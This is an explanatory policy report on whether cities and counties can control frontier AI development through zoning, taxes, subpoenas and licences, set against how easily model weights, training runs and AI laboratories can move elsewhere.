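# Can Local Governments Control Frontier AI Development?

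## What would it mean for a local government to control frontier AI development?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build nearly all of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and a few rivals in China. To regulate these models, legislators need a more precise definition, and they have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

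To control frontier AI development, a local government would have to be able to stop it, slow it, or attach conditions to it. Development here means building and training a model, as opposed to deployment, which means selling it or putting it to use. Arguments about who should govern frontier development have mostly concerned nations and U.S. states. *Subnational Practices in AI Policy* (Klaus and Polsky, 2023), a survey of what cities and regions were doing about AI, describes national governments as having the lead on catastrophic risk. But every company has its offices in some city, and every data center stands in some county or township, and those local governments have their own powers over land, taxes and business.

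### How developers make a frontier model, and where

Work on a frontier model starts in offices, where researchers choose the model's design, gather the text and other data it will learn from, write the training software and try out ideas on small models first. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are just to the south in Mountain View and Menlo Park. All four also employ people elsewhere, and AI firms have expanded rapidly in New York, as The Business Times noted in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

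Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, designs most of the chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them, chiefly in Taiwan. Tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips then go into a data center, a very large building with heavy supplies of power and cooling. xAI's data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led community groups challenged its pollution and the lack of public oversight. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the present opposition to data centers to that dispute.

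The training run turns all this into a model. The software feeds in a piece of text, the chips calculate how far off the model's prediction of the next word was, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The engineers who start and watch the run may be in San Francisco while the chips are several states away. The run needs a large building because it uses so many chips. By a rough estimate, one chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, working at 40% of that speed, would take about 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand such chips take about a month, and with their cooling they draw roughly 150 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use.

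Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. These files and suitable computers are enough to run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The weights are therefore located wherever someone keeps a copy. To deploy the model, the company loads copies into data centers in many regions and sells access over the internet, so the model is used wherever its customers are.

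### What powers local governments have

American local governments have no special authority over AI. What they have is a set of general powers, several of which touch one of the steps just described:

- Zoning and building permits settle what an owner may build on a piece of land. In the November 2026 elections voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers outright, and voters in Conneaut banned those using more than 25 megawatts, as Trapnell reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).
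- Taxes fall on property and, in some cities, on business receipts. A county can tax a data center's land and buildings, or forgo the tax to attract it.
- Licences make permission a condition of doing business. One bill before the New York City Council would require third-party validation of some AI systems before anyone deploys them in the city.
- Public utilities give a city a say over supply. Memphis owns the utility that delivers electricity and water to xAI's site.
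- Purchasing lets a city set terms as a customer. Klaus and Polsky include joint purchasing with other jurisdictions among the ways to influence the industry.
- Investigation by subpoena compels a company to give evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 after the Speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, The Business Times reported.
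- Lawsuits bring in a court. New York City began legal action after SpaceX, which owns xAI, stayed away from that hearing despite a subpoena, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

A city's powers depend on its state. The federal Constitution divides authority between the nation and the states and does not mention cities. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026) traces how the states have filled that gap, beginning with John F. Dillon, a nineteenth-century chief justice of Iowa who considered city governments extravagant and corrupt. Under Dillon's rule, a city owes its existence and all its powers to the state legislature. It has only the powers that the legislature expressly grants, those necessarily implied by such grants, and those essential to the city's purposes, "not simply convenient, but indispensable". Courts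 resolve any doubt against the city. Under a strict form of this rule, a city could probably point to a statute that lets it zone land but would struggle to find one that lets it inspect a training run.

States responded by adopting home rule, which comes in two main forms. The older form, which Missouri introduced in its 1875 constitution, gives a city power over its own "municipal affairs" and protects its laws on those affairs from the state. California, where most of the laboratories are, uses this form. But judges decide what counts as municipal, and they have often read the word narrowly. A city would have trouble persuading them that an AI model used around the world is a municipal affair. The newer form, which *Home Rule Reinforcement* identifies as the majority approach among home-rule states, lets a city legislate on anything the state legislature could, so the city may well have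 the power to regulate a laboratory. But the legislature can take back any of the power it has given.

A state takes back local power through preemption, which MARC's *Local Government Authority* (2024), a guide from a Kansas City regional council, defines as the use of state law to nullify a local ordinance or power. A legislature can preempt explicitly, as California did in 2025 when SB 53, its frontier-AI law, overrode local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk. Courts can also infer preemption from a state law that doesn't mention cities, and their tests are so vague that the outcome is hard to predict. Ohio's cities have had home rule since 1912, but the state can still override their ordinances on matters such as the minimum wage, as the textbook chapter *Intergovernmental Relationships* explains.

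Congress can preempt state and city laws, but it had not done so for AI by the end of November 2026. The main attempts to override state AI laws had been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

### City rules on AI so far

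The view that cities can govern AI is called "AI localism". Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane of New York University's GovLab argued for it in a syndicated essay that the Khaleej Times ran as *AI is making modern cities more efficient* (2020). They argued that local officials see a policy's trade-offs up close, can adapt it to local conditions and can involve residents. They also warned that close local networks can let an industry capture its regulators, and that rules that differ from city to city can be incompatible. Capture seems a particular risk with frontier AI, since a laboratory may be among its home city's most valuable employers.

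Their examples, however, are nearly all about uses of AI. The best known is San Francisco's May 2019 ban, which stopped the police and other city agencies from using facial recognition to identify residents. Route Fifty's *Debate* (2022) adds New York City's effort to regulate the sale of automated hiring systems. In Toronto, civic groups got Sidewalk Labs, an Alphabet venture that planned to run services through sensors across the city, to accept six guidelines for responsible AI. A large technology company had made a concession, but it concerned what the company would install in Toronto. *The AI Localism Canvas* (Verhulst, Young and Sloane, 2021) gives officials a way to classify such measures, and The GovLab's *What does AI Localism look like in action?* defines the field as local action on "the use of AI within a city or regional state". More recent examples also concern uses of AI. The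 GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025) features guidelines for city staff, nudges to suppliers and AI-assisted public deliberation. Klaus and Polsky likewise found that most local efforts concerned governments' own use of the technology.

The record of AI localism is decent evidence that cities can govern deployment on their own streets and in their own offices, but it is hardly any evidence about training runs. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave model development elsewhere alone. (They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in the answer.) But their complaint about New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, shows how hard it is to separate the two. The act applies to models deployed in New York, and they object that it could therefore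 bind a company that does all its training in another state. If they are right, a rule about deployment can affect development elsewhere, as long as the developer wants access to the market.

A local rule on AI sales would not apply to a company that trains a model and uses it only internally. A rule on AI systems already in use may not stop companies from developing stronger ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, told the New York City Council that a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help in the short term, but that frontier development itself needed to slow down.

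### The argument that development escapes

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The Washington Times published a plainer version of this argument in 2024: models may come from Silicon Valley, but they "do not stay there". Both opposed state laws, but the reasoning looks even stronger against city laws, because a company can leave a city more easily than a state. Applied to local government, the full argument is as follows.

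1. A local government can control an activity only through people and things that stay in its territory and that no national government holds instead.
2. Model weights can leave, because they are files.
3. Laboratories can leave, because they consist of staff and offices.
4. Compute, the chips and machine time that training needs, can leave too, because developers can build or rent data centers elsewhere; where it cannot leave, national governments hold it.
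5. Frontier development depends on nothing else that a local government could hold.
6. Therefore frontier development escapes local control.

The two sources support these premises less than one might expect. People in every state can use a model trained in California, but this fact about deployment does not show that the model could have been trained as easily in Nevada. Even the free movement of data depends partly on law. R Street's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states*, which opposes local "technological geofences", says that data flows freely in the United States because public policies allow it.

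Whether a local government can control an AI laboratory also depends on whether the laboratory would rather leave than comply. No law keeps a laboratory in San Francisco, but a company that is free to leave may still comply if the rule is less of a burden than moving, which includes losing staff who refuse to go. A data center that leaves one county also has to move to another. Companies may therefore be able to escape a single local government acting alone, but it does not follow that they could escape many acting at once. In November 2026, voters backed new limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers.

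A national government's power over AI development doesn't automatically displace a local government's. The federal government can decide which chips may be exported while a county decides whether a data center may be built. To override the county, the federal government would have to preempt its authority or take over the asset. The White House's framework proposes neither for land use and would leave the siting of AI infrastructure to state zoning law.

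The counter-argument is that some inputs to AI development cannot easily move, such as a finished data center, its grid connection, and perhaps the people who know how to carry out the training. A government with legal power over an input in its jurisdiction can constrain development until the developer is able to replace that input. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports early market commentary that sites already running or fully approved are gaining value as local limits make new ones slower to bring online, which is what one would expect if sites were hard to replace. But the article also notes that state law often protects existing approvals as vested rights, meaning that rules adopted later do not apply to them. New local rules may therefore have the least effect on the buildings that are hardest to move.

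Much of the disagreement is about how long a developer would need to replace a lost site or team. If it takes a few months, the claim that developers can escape local control is close to right. If it takes years, a local refusal can make a developer fall behind its competitors, because models don't stay at the frontier for long.

### Power, effect and legitimacy

A local government may have the legal power to keep out a large data center without being able to stop frontier AI development. Under the Ohio caps of 25 megawatts, for example, a site could hold about 17,000 chips and would reach 10^26 operations in a little under six months, on the assumptions of the estimate above. The caps would therefore not rule out training a model that counts as frontier in law, though a developer with rivals would probably build elsewhere rather than accept the delay.

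A local government can also get companies to cooperate without first proving its legal power over them. Three companies agreed to appear before the New York City Council after only a warning of a subpoena, so no judge had to decide whether the council could compel them.

Whether a town's residents should decide is a separate question from whether they have the legal power to do so or whether their decision would have any practical effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a strain of economic theory that would assign each issue to the most local government able to manage it, provided that government also bears the full effects of its policies. A county that refuses a data center because of its noise or water use meets that standard fairly well. If the county refuses it to slow frontier AI, however, it is also deciding for many people who live elsewhere, whether the delay would harm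 them or make them safer.

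## Can models and training runs be moved out of a jurisdiction?

A model's weights can easily leave a jurisdiction. The French company Mistral made its model Mistral Large 4 generally available in November 2026. According to Mistral (2026), it has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. At two bytes per parameter, the files total 2.1 terabytes. Transferring them takes 28 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or a little over three days on a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

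Mistral Large 4 is also an open-weight model, so anyone may download it, and a developer cannot reverse that kind of release. Even if Mistral took the files off its website under a court order, everyone who had already downloaded them would still have a working copy and could pass it on. Similarly, a shutdown switch, which a proposed New York rule would require, stops only the copies that its operator runs.

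A government can still regulate a developer after its model files have left the jurisdiction. Governments regulate banks by licensing, fining and suing them, even though bank records can cross a border in seconds. A court with power over OpenAI could likewise order it to stop selling a model without knowing where the files are. This approach works much less well against people who hold copies of open weights, since there may be thousands of them and nobody has a list.

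Running a frontier model for many users also takes a lot of equipment. Eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can just about hold one copy of Mistral Large 4, and each copy can serve only a limited number of people at once. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's data center capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and reports an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI could copy its weights to another state within an hour, but it would need spare data centers there to keep serving its customers.

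In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, though the lag may differ in other fields. The best open-weight model in cyber was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a state kept a closed model off its market because it was too good at hacking, residents could probably download a comparable open-weight model about half a year later. This seriously limits what deployment rules can achieve. It matters less for controlling training, because Z.ai also had to train its model on a large number of chips in some particular place.

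### Why a training run needs a large site

Engineers can move an unfinished training run almost as easily as a finished model. They regularly save the run's state as a checkpoint, which holds the weights and some running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. A checkpoint is commonly about 12 bytes per parameter, so one for a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take under three hours to cross the same 10-gigabit link. The engineers could then resume the run elsewhere if they had another set of chips there.

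That set would have to be very large. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run above that number. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* allots 10 gigawatts to about 3.7 million Nvidia chips of the same generation, or 2.7 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 270 megawatts.

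The chips also have to exchange results constantly. In ordinary training, the software divides each batch of text among the chips. Each chip works out a gradient, the set of changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on its share. The chips then pool their gradients, all make the same update to the model, and begin the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that they do this several times a second. Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer at Microsoft, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow link leaves all the other chips idle.

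Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an example of this procedure run over home internet connections. The model has 671 billion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's V3, and each gradient contains one 32-bit number per parameter. Sending a gradient and receiving the pooled result takes about eight days at 60 megabits per second. The run needs about 235,000 updates, so it would take about 5,000 years. Inside a data center, much faster cables reduce each exchange to a fraction of a second.

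A developer that loses its only site may therefore wait a long time for a replacement. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database updated in November 2026, finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A grid connection can take longer. Epoch AI puts the processing time for requests above 200 megawatts at more than 55 months, although some developers start with their own generators. These delays are much longer than the half-year lag between closed and open-weight models, but they matter only to a developer that has no spare capacity and cannot divide the run among smaller sites.

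### Dividing a run among linked campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to divide a training run. A large company can link several of its own data centers, or many small participants can pool their chips over the internet. Linking data centers is much closer to current frontier practice.

Epoch AI estimated what a very large distributed training run would need. The hypothetical cluster draws 10 gigawatts from 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer fiber-optic ring connects them. It trains a model of 72 trillion parameters for about 100 days. Each batch takes roughly five seconds to process, and Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the sites to pool their gradients, so that communication would lengthen the run by 5 percent at most. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel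 the length of the network. Bandwidth is the harder part, since each link has to carry 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the servers.

This is a calculation, and nobody has built such a cluster. Smaller projects suggest that the principle is sound. Epoch AI reports that Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, and that Nvidia tested the technique on a model of 340 billion parameters with two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber so that they can work on one training job. It put them so far apart because of the availability of land and power. Microsoft's announcement is promotional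 and does not name a model that the two sites have trained together. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site has 636 megawatts of power for computing equipment and the equivalent of 769,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago. The Wisconsin site had 369 megawatts, which Epoch AI projects will reach 2,263 in 2028.

Long network links between data centers do cause problems for training. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) describes runs on tens of thousands of GPUs as already spanning several data centers. When data from a distant site arrives during heavy traffic inside the receiving one, the network drops packets, and the sender is too far away to slow down in time. The researchers stored the dropped packets near the destination until the congestion cleared, which shortened each training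 step by up to 14 percent in their tests. This engineering problem seems unlikely to stop a company that has a strong reason to spread out.

Dividing a run among many sites reduces how much any one local government can disrupt it. If a county closed a 300-megawatt site in Epoch AI's hypothetical network, the network would lose 3 percent of its power and a 100-day run would take about 103 days. But the developer would need permission to build in many more places, and permits for thousands of kilometers of cable between them. Epoch AI lists differing local rules as a disadvantage of the plan and expects companies to prefer a single large campus wherever they can get the power. OpenAI's choice of one Texas site for GPT-6 Astra fits that expectation.

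Developers might even get around the limits that Ohio voters have adopted by splitting a training run across small sites, since a cap on each site does not limit the total size of a run. The Conneaut measure allows up to 25 megawatts per site, so a run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra's, at 270 megawatts, would fit into eleven sites. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model this way, and doing so would be awkward.

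### Training with little communication

The need for fast dedicated links would mostly disappear if the sites could communicate less. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, aims at this. It works as follows:

1. Each of M sites receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, with no contact with the others.
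3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with, which gives the total change it has made.
4. The software averages these changes over the M sites. In symbols, Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_start − θ_m), where θ_start is the shared starting point and θ_m is the copy at site m.
5. A second optimizer uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site starts again from the result.

The sites communicate once every H steps, so the traffic falls by a factor of H. The original experiments used values of H up to 500 with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. In the 5,000-year example above, H = 500 cuts the time to about ten years, and sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones cuts it further to about fifteen months, still on a home connection.

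The original DiLoCo makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes this requirement. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and leaves out any site that has failed. A site that comes back copies the current model and rejoins. The researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With the work divided among eight groups of chips, the cluster spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, against 58 percent for a conventional system that could also drop failed machines. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with the new method did about as well on standard tests as conventionally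 trained ones.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can supply, and the run was more than twenty times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. In the team's benchmark comparison, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent and conventionally trained models averaged 64.4 percent.

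The researchers designed the system to survive broken chips, but a court order that closed one site would affect the run in much the same way as a hardware failure. The remaining sites would continue the run, and the developer could add a new site without stopping it. If the method works at frontier scale, a single local government could slow a run that is under way but could hardly stop it. Whether it will work at that scale is still very uncertain, because the 12-billion-parameter model has about a ninetieth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4, and the million-chip results come from simulations that the team ran on about a thousand real chips.

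Other results are less favorable. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports training a small model across three supercomputers with a system based on DiLoCo. Communication took only 6 percent of the time, but the model's final perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained at a single site. The researchers concluded that the value of such training today is "operational rather than competitive". Epoch AI cites earlier experiments with results between these and Google's, in which going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training computation by a third. Google's team had better-tuned software and found that the gap narrows as models grow, which may explain much of the difference. Nobody outside the large laboratories can check whether the gap closes completely for a frontier model.

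Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across locations than the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from text. Developers usually use it to improve the model after that stage. The model attempts many problems, and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and the machines that produce them can use a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date. Epoch AI reports that the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines over the internet in this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. As laboratories devote more of their computing to reinforcement learning, more of development becomes fairly easy to move.

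### Training by volunteers over the internet

The same methods let people who own no large data center train a model together. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run that produced the model of that name, which its developers say is the largest of this kind. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At least 70 participants joined during the run, with at most 20 contributing to any one update, and each was expected to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates over ordinary internet connections, and repeated the cycle, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time.

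Anyone with the hardware could join the run, and a reward system attracted replacements when someone left. A data center ordinance would have very little effect on such a run, because twenty participants with eight chips each would need less than half a megawatt in total, spread over twenty places. If a city found and shut down one site, the run would lose eight chips until a replacement joined.

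But Covenant-72B is far from the frontier. Lidin and colleagues report that it scores about the same on several tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The training run used about 5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 1/200 of the legal threshold of 10^26.

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs completed over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest frontier models. The biggest active network could sustain 9 × 10^17 operations per second, and would take three and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. Computation for these projects had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier training. If both rates held, which Epoch AI doubts, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest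 volunteer computing project in history, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin is a more worrying comparison, since its miners have assembled some $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a frontier-scale cluster. But they did so because mining was profitable, and it isn't clear how contributors would earn as much from a model whose weights anyone can download.

Training over the internet is a poor way for OpenAI or Google to escape a county's rules, since both can afford data centers that do the job more efficiently. It matters more for smaller groups. If volunteers can train models that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier, rules that depend on finding large buildings won't cover those models.

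### Campuses abroad and in orbit

A developer could also leave the country. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners, including the Emirati company G42, planned a 1-gigawatt cluster there and expected to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. That is less than a third of the power that Epoch AI estimates is supplied for computing at Microsoft's Atlanta site, but it could probably support a training run somewhat smaller than GPT-6 Astra's.

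The supply of chips was a tighter limit than the buildings. In November 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory that moved its training to the Gulf to avoid a county board would then depend on export approval from Washington and on a foreign host government. A company that objected only to a local zoning rule would usually find it easier to move to another American county.

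Distance is a smaller obstacle. Light in fiber takes about 65 milliseconds to cover the 13,000 kilometers between Texas and Abu Dhabi, and a run entirely in Abu Dhabi would need a connection to Texas only to send checkpoints back. A run split between the two would need much more capacity than undersea cables offer, unless the developer used a method like DiLoCo, which reduces communication between sites during training.

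Several companies have proposed putting chips in orbit, outside every county. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027. Starcloud, a start-up, sent a single H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. By comparison, the Atlanta site has the equivalent of 769,000 H100s.

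The engineering is hard to scale up from there. A 270-megawatt run would need about two-thirds of a square kilometer of solar panels at 30 percent efficiency. With no air or water to carry heat away, the satellites could shed it only by radiating it from large surfaces. A cluster of separate satellites would also face the same communication problem as divided runs on the ground, with lasers in place of cables. These problems don't rule out orbital training in the long run, but a filing for a million satellites is very weak evidence that a laboratory could use them to avoid a local rule in the next few years.

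A training run in Abu Dhabi or in orbit would still need a laboratory's staff to design it, start it and deal with its failures.

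## Would AI laboratories leave a city that regulated them?

A laboratory that disliked a San Francisco rule could move its researchers to Mountain View, about forty miles away, and keep nearly everything that makes the Bay Area useful to it. It would lose far more by moving to Texas. Several technology founders and companies have moved their homes, headquarters or legal registrations out of California, but OpenAI and Anthropic have kept adding offices in the state.

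### The theory of exit

The economist Charles Tiebout gave the standard account of moving between localities in "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956). Governments have trouble finding out how much people want parks or police, because people can benefit from them without admitting what they would pay. Tiebout argued that people reveal these preferences by choosing to live in the locality whose taxes and services suit them best. His model assumes that people move freely, know what every locality offers, have many to choose from, and earn the same income wherever they live. It also assumes that no locality's policies affect its neighbors. Frontier AI fits these assumptions badly, because researchers' pay depends on a few employers in a few metropolitan areas, and a disaster that began in a San Francisco laboratory could harm people anywhere.

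A nation can restrict immigration, imports and flows of money, but a city cannot stop workers or businesses from leaving. In *City Limits* (1981), the political scientist Paul Peterson argued that city leaders must therefore protect their city's economic position before anything else. He expected them to favor policies that attract business and to leave redistribution to the national government, since the people who pay for it can move away. On this account, a city rule against catastrophic AI risk looks unattractive because its cost would fall on a large local employer, while most of the people it protected would live elsewhere. Peterson's argument could apply even if no company moved, because officials who merely expect a departure may never propose the rule.

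Richard Schragger, a law professor, argued in *City Power* (2016) that businesses depend on local workers, suppliers and customers, and that city officials have much less influence over growth than they suppose. If low taxes and light regulation do little to attract investment, a city loses little by raising taxes or regulating more. He gives local minimum-wage laws as one example of cities regulating anyway. In his view, state law restricts cities more than the threat of businesses leaving does.

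Peterson and Schragger would therefore predict different responses from a laboratory facing a strict local rule. Which prediction is more accurate depends on what the laboratory would lose by moving.

### Where the laboratories are

OpenAI passed a million square feet of offices in San Francisco in March 2026 (The Real Deal, *OpenAI surges past 1M sf of offices in SF*, 2026), and The Real Deal (2026) confirmed OpenAI's lease of a campus in Mountain View the same month. In January 2026, 1,300 of Anthropic's 2,500 employees worked in the Bay Area (SFist, *Anthropic Signs Lease For Entire 27-Story Downtown Tower*, 2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and another large group of researchers in Mountain View. Meta is in Menlo Park, and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, built its research team in Palo Alto.

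Most American frontier research is spread across at least four cities within about forty miles of one another, so a San Francisco ordinance would cover the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic but not those of the other three companies.

Among laboratories outside the United States, Mistral is in Paris, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team are in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai are in Beijing.

Most U.S. workers with AI skills are outside the Bay Area. *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), from the commercial real estate company CBRE, puts 98,699 of them in the Bay Area in June 2026, compared with 67,949 in the New York area, 41,591 in Seattle and 33,515 in Washington, D.C. These four areas together have 37 percent of the national total, which implies that the Bay Area has about 15 percent. But CBRE's count includes people who apply AI at banks and consulting firms.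 The Bay Area's share of the researchers who design frontier models must be much higher, although no public count of them seems to exist.

Investment is more concentrated. CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the Bay Area has attracted 80 percent of U.S. venture funding for AI since 2020 and has most of the country's largest AI start-ups. *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?* (Fox, 2026) reports that California companies received 85 percent of all U.S. venture capital in the first quarter of 2026, up from 60 percent in 2025. A few very large deals probably explain much of that increase, since Anthropic alone raised $30 billion in February. The companies also spend a great deal of this money on computing in other states, so the figures indicate the companies' locations more reliably than where the work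 happens.

New York is the most plausible alternative. The Bay Area and New York each added more than 20,000 AI workers in a year, and New York now has more technology workers overall, according to The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco*. Anthropic had about 15,500 square feet in Manhattan when Commercial Observer's *AI Giant Anthropic Near Deal to Lease All of 330 Hudson Street* (2026) reported that it was negotiating to lease a building of about 466,000. The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026) confirmed the deal in July. The building has about half as much space as Anthropic has leased in San Francisco. Anthropic has also leased 113,000 square feet in Seattle, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic expands in Seattle, signs South Lake Union lease*. In September it announced an expansion in Cambridge, Massachusetts,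 where a biotechnology cluster grew under a local law on research.

Offices in other cities let a laboratory leave gradually. Anthropic could keep its San Francisco headquarters but put its next thousand researchers in Manhattan, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a local rule had influenced the decision.

### What inventors gain from a large cluster

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, estimated how much inventors benefit from being near others in their field. The ten largest computer science clusters had 69 percent of all U.S. inventors in that field. Moretti followed 109,846 inventors through patent records from 1971 to 2007 and compared the same inventor's output in clusters of different sizes, because a comparison between different inventors could simply show that better inventors choose bigger clusters.

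Enrico Moretti found that an inventor in a cluster 10 percent larger produces about 0.7 percent more patents a year, an elasticity of about 0.07. He also studied Rochester, New York, where the collapse of Kodak's film business cut the local high-tech cluster by about half. Rochester inventors who worked outside Kodak and outside photography became about 21 percent less productive relative to inventors in other cities, a much larger loss than the 5 percent or so that the elasticity implies for halving a cluster.

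CBRE's counts of AI workers can serve as cluster sizes for a rough illustration. With an elasticity of 0.07, a researcher who moved from the Bay Area to New York would lose between 2 and 3 percent of her productivity, and one who moved to Dallas, which has 29,840 AI workers, would lose about 8 percent. For a laboratory, moving to New York would be like losing one researcher in forty, and moving to Dallas like losing one in twelve. If Rochester is the better guide, the losses would be several times larger.

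The loss for AI could be larger or smaller than this. Frontier laboratories publish less than they used to, so what one company learns probably reaches another mainly when people change jobs or talk to friends. Changing jobs is easy in California because the state refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival. Texas enforces reasonable ones. But a laboratory that moved all its researchers together would keep the contacts inside the company, and for a company with thousands of staff these may matter more than contacts outside it. Moretti's data also end in 2007, before video calls and shared software made distant collaboration so much easier. A loss of a few percent seems plausible for a move to New York, though patents are a poor measure of progress on a language model.

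Moretti measured clusters by metropolitan region, so a researcher who moves from San Francisco to Mountain View stays in the same cluster. Clustering therefore gives a laboratory a reason to stay in the Bay Area, but little reason to prefer one of the region's cities to another. The Bay Area has about a hundred cities, each with its own government.

### How scientists respond to state taxes

People in a large cluster still respond to cost. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson 2017) studied "star scientists", the top 5 percent of inventors by number of patents over the previous ten years. It used the home states listed on patents to track moves between every pair of states from 1977 to 2010, in about 260,000 yearly observations. It tested whether moves from one state to another increased after the tax difference between them changed. This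 method removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as California's weather or the presence of Silicon Valley.

Moretti and Wilson estimate that if after-tax income in one state rises by 1 percent relative to another, the net flow of star scientists toward it rises by 1.8 percent in the long run. But few scientists move in any year, so the effect on the total number in a state is smaller, about 0.4 percent a year. The estimates imply that New York's 2006 cut in its top income tax rate, from 7.5 to 6.85 percent, gained the state about three star scientists a year, or 2.6 percent over a decade. Corporate taxes had a similar effect on the flow. Other studies that Moretti and Wilson cite found no migration in response to taxes on millionaires in California and New Jersey.

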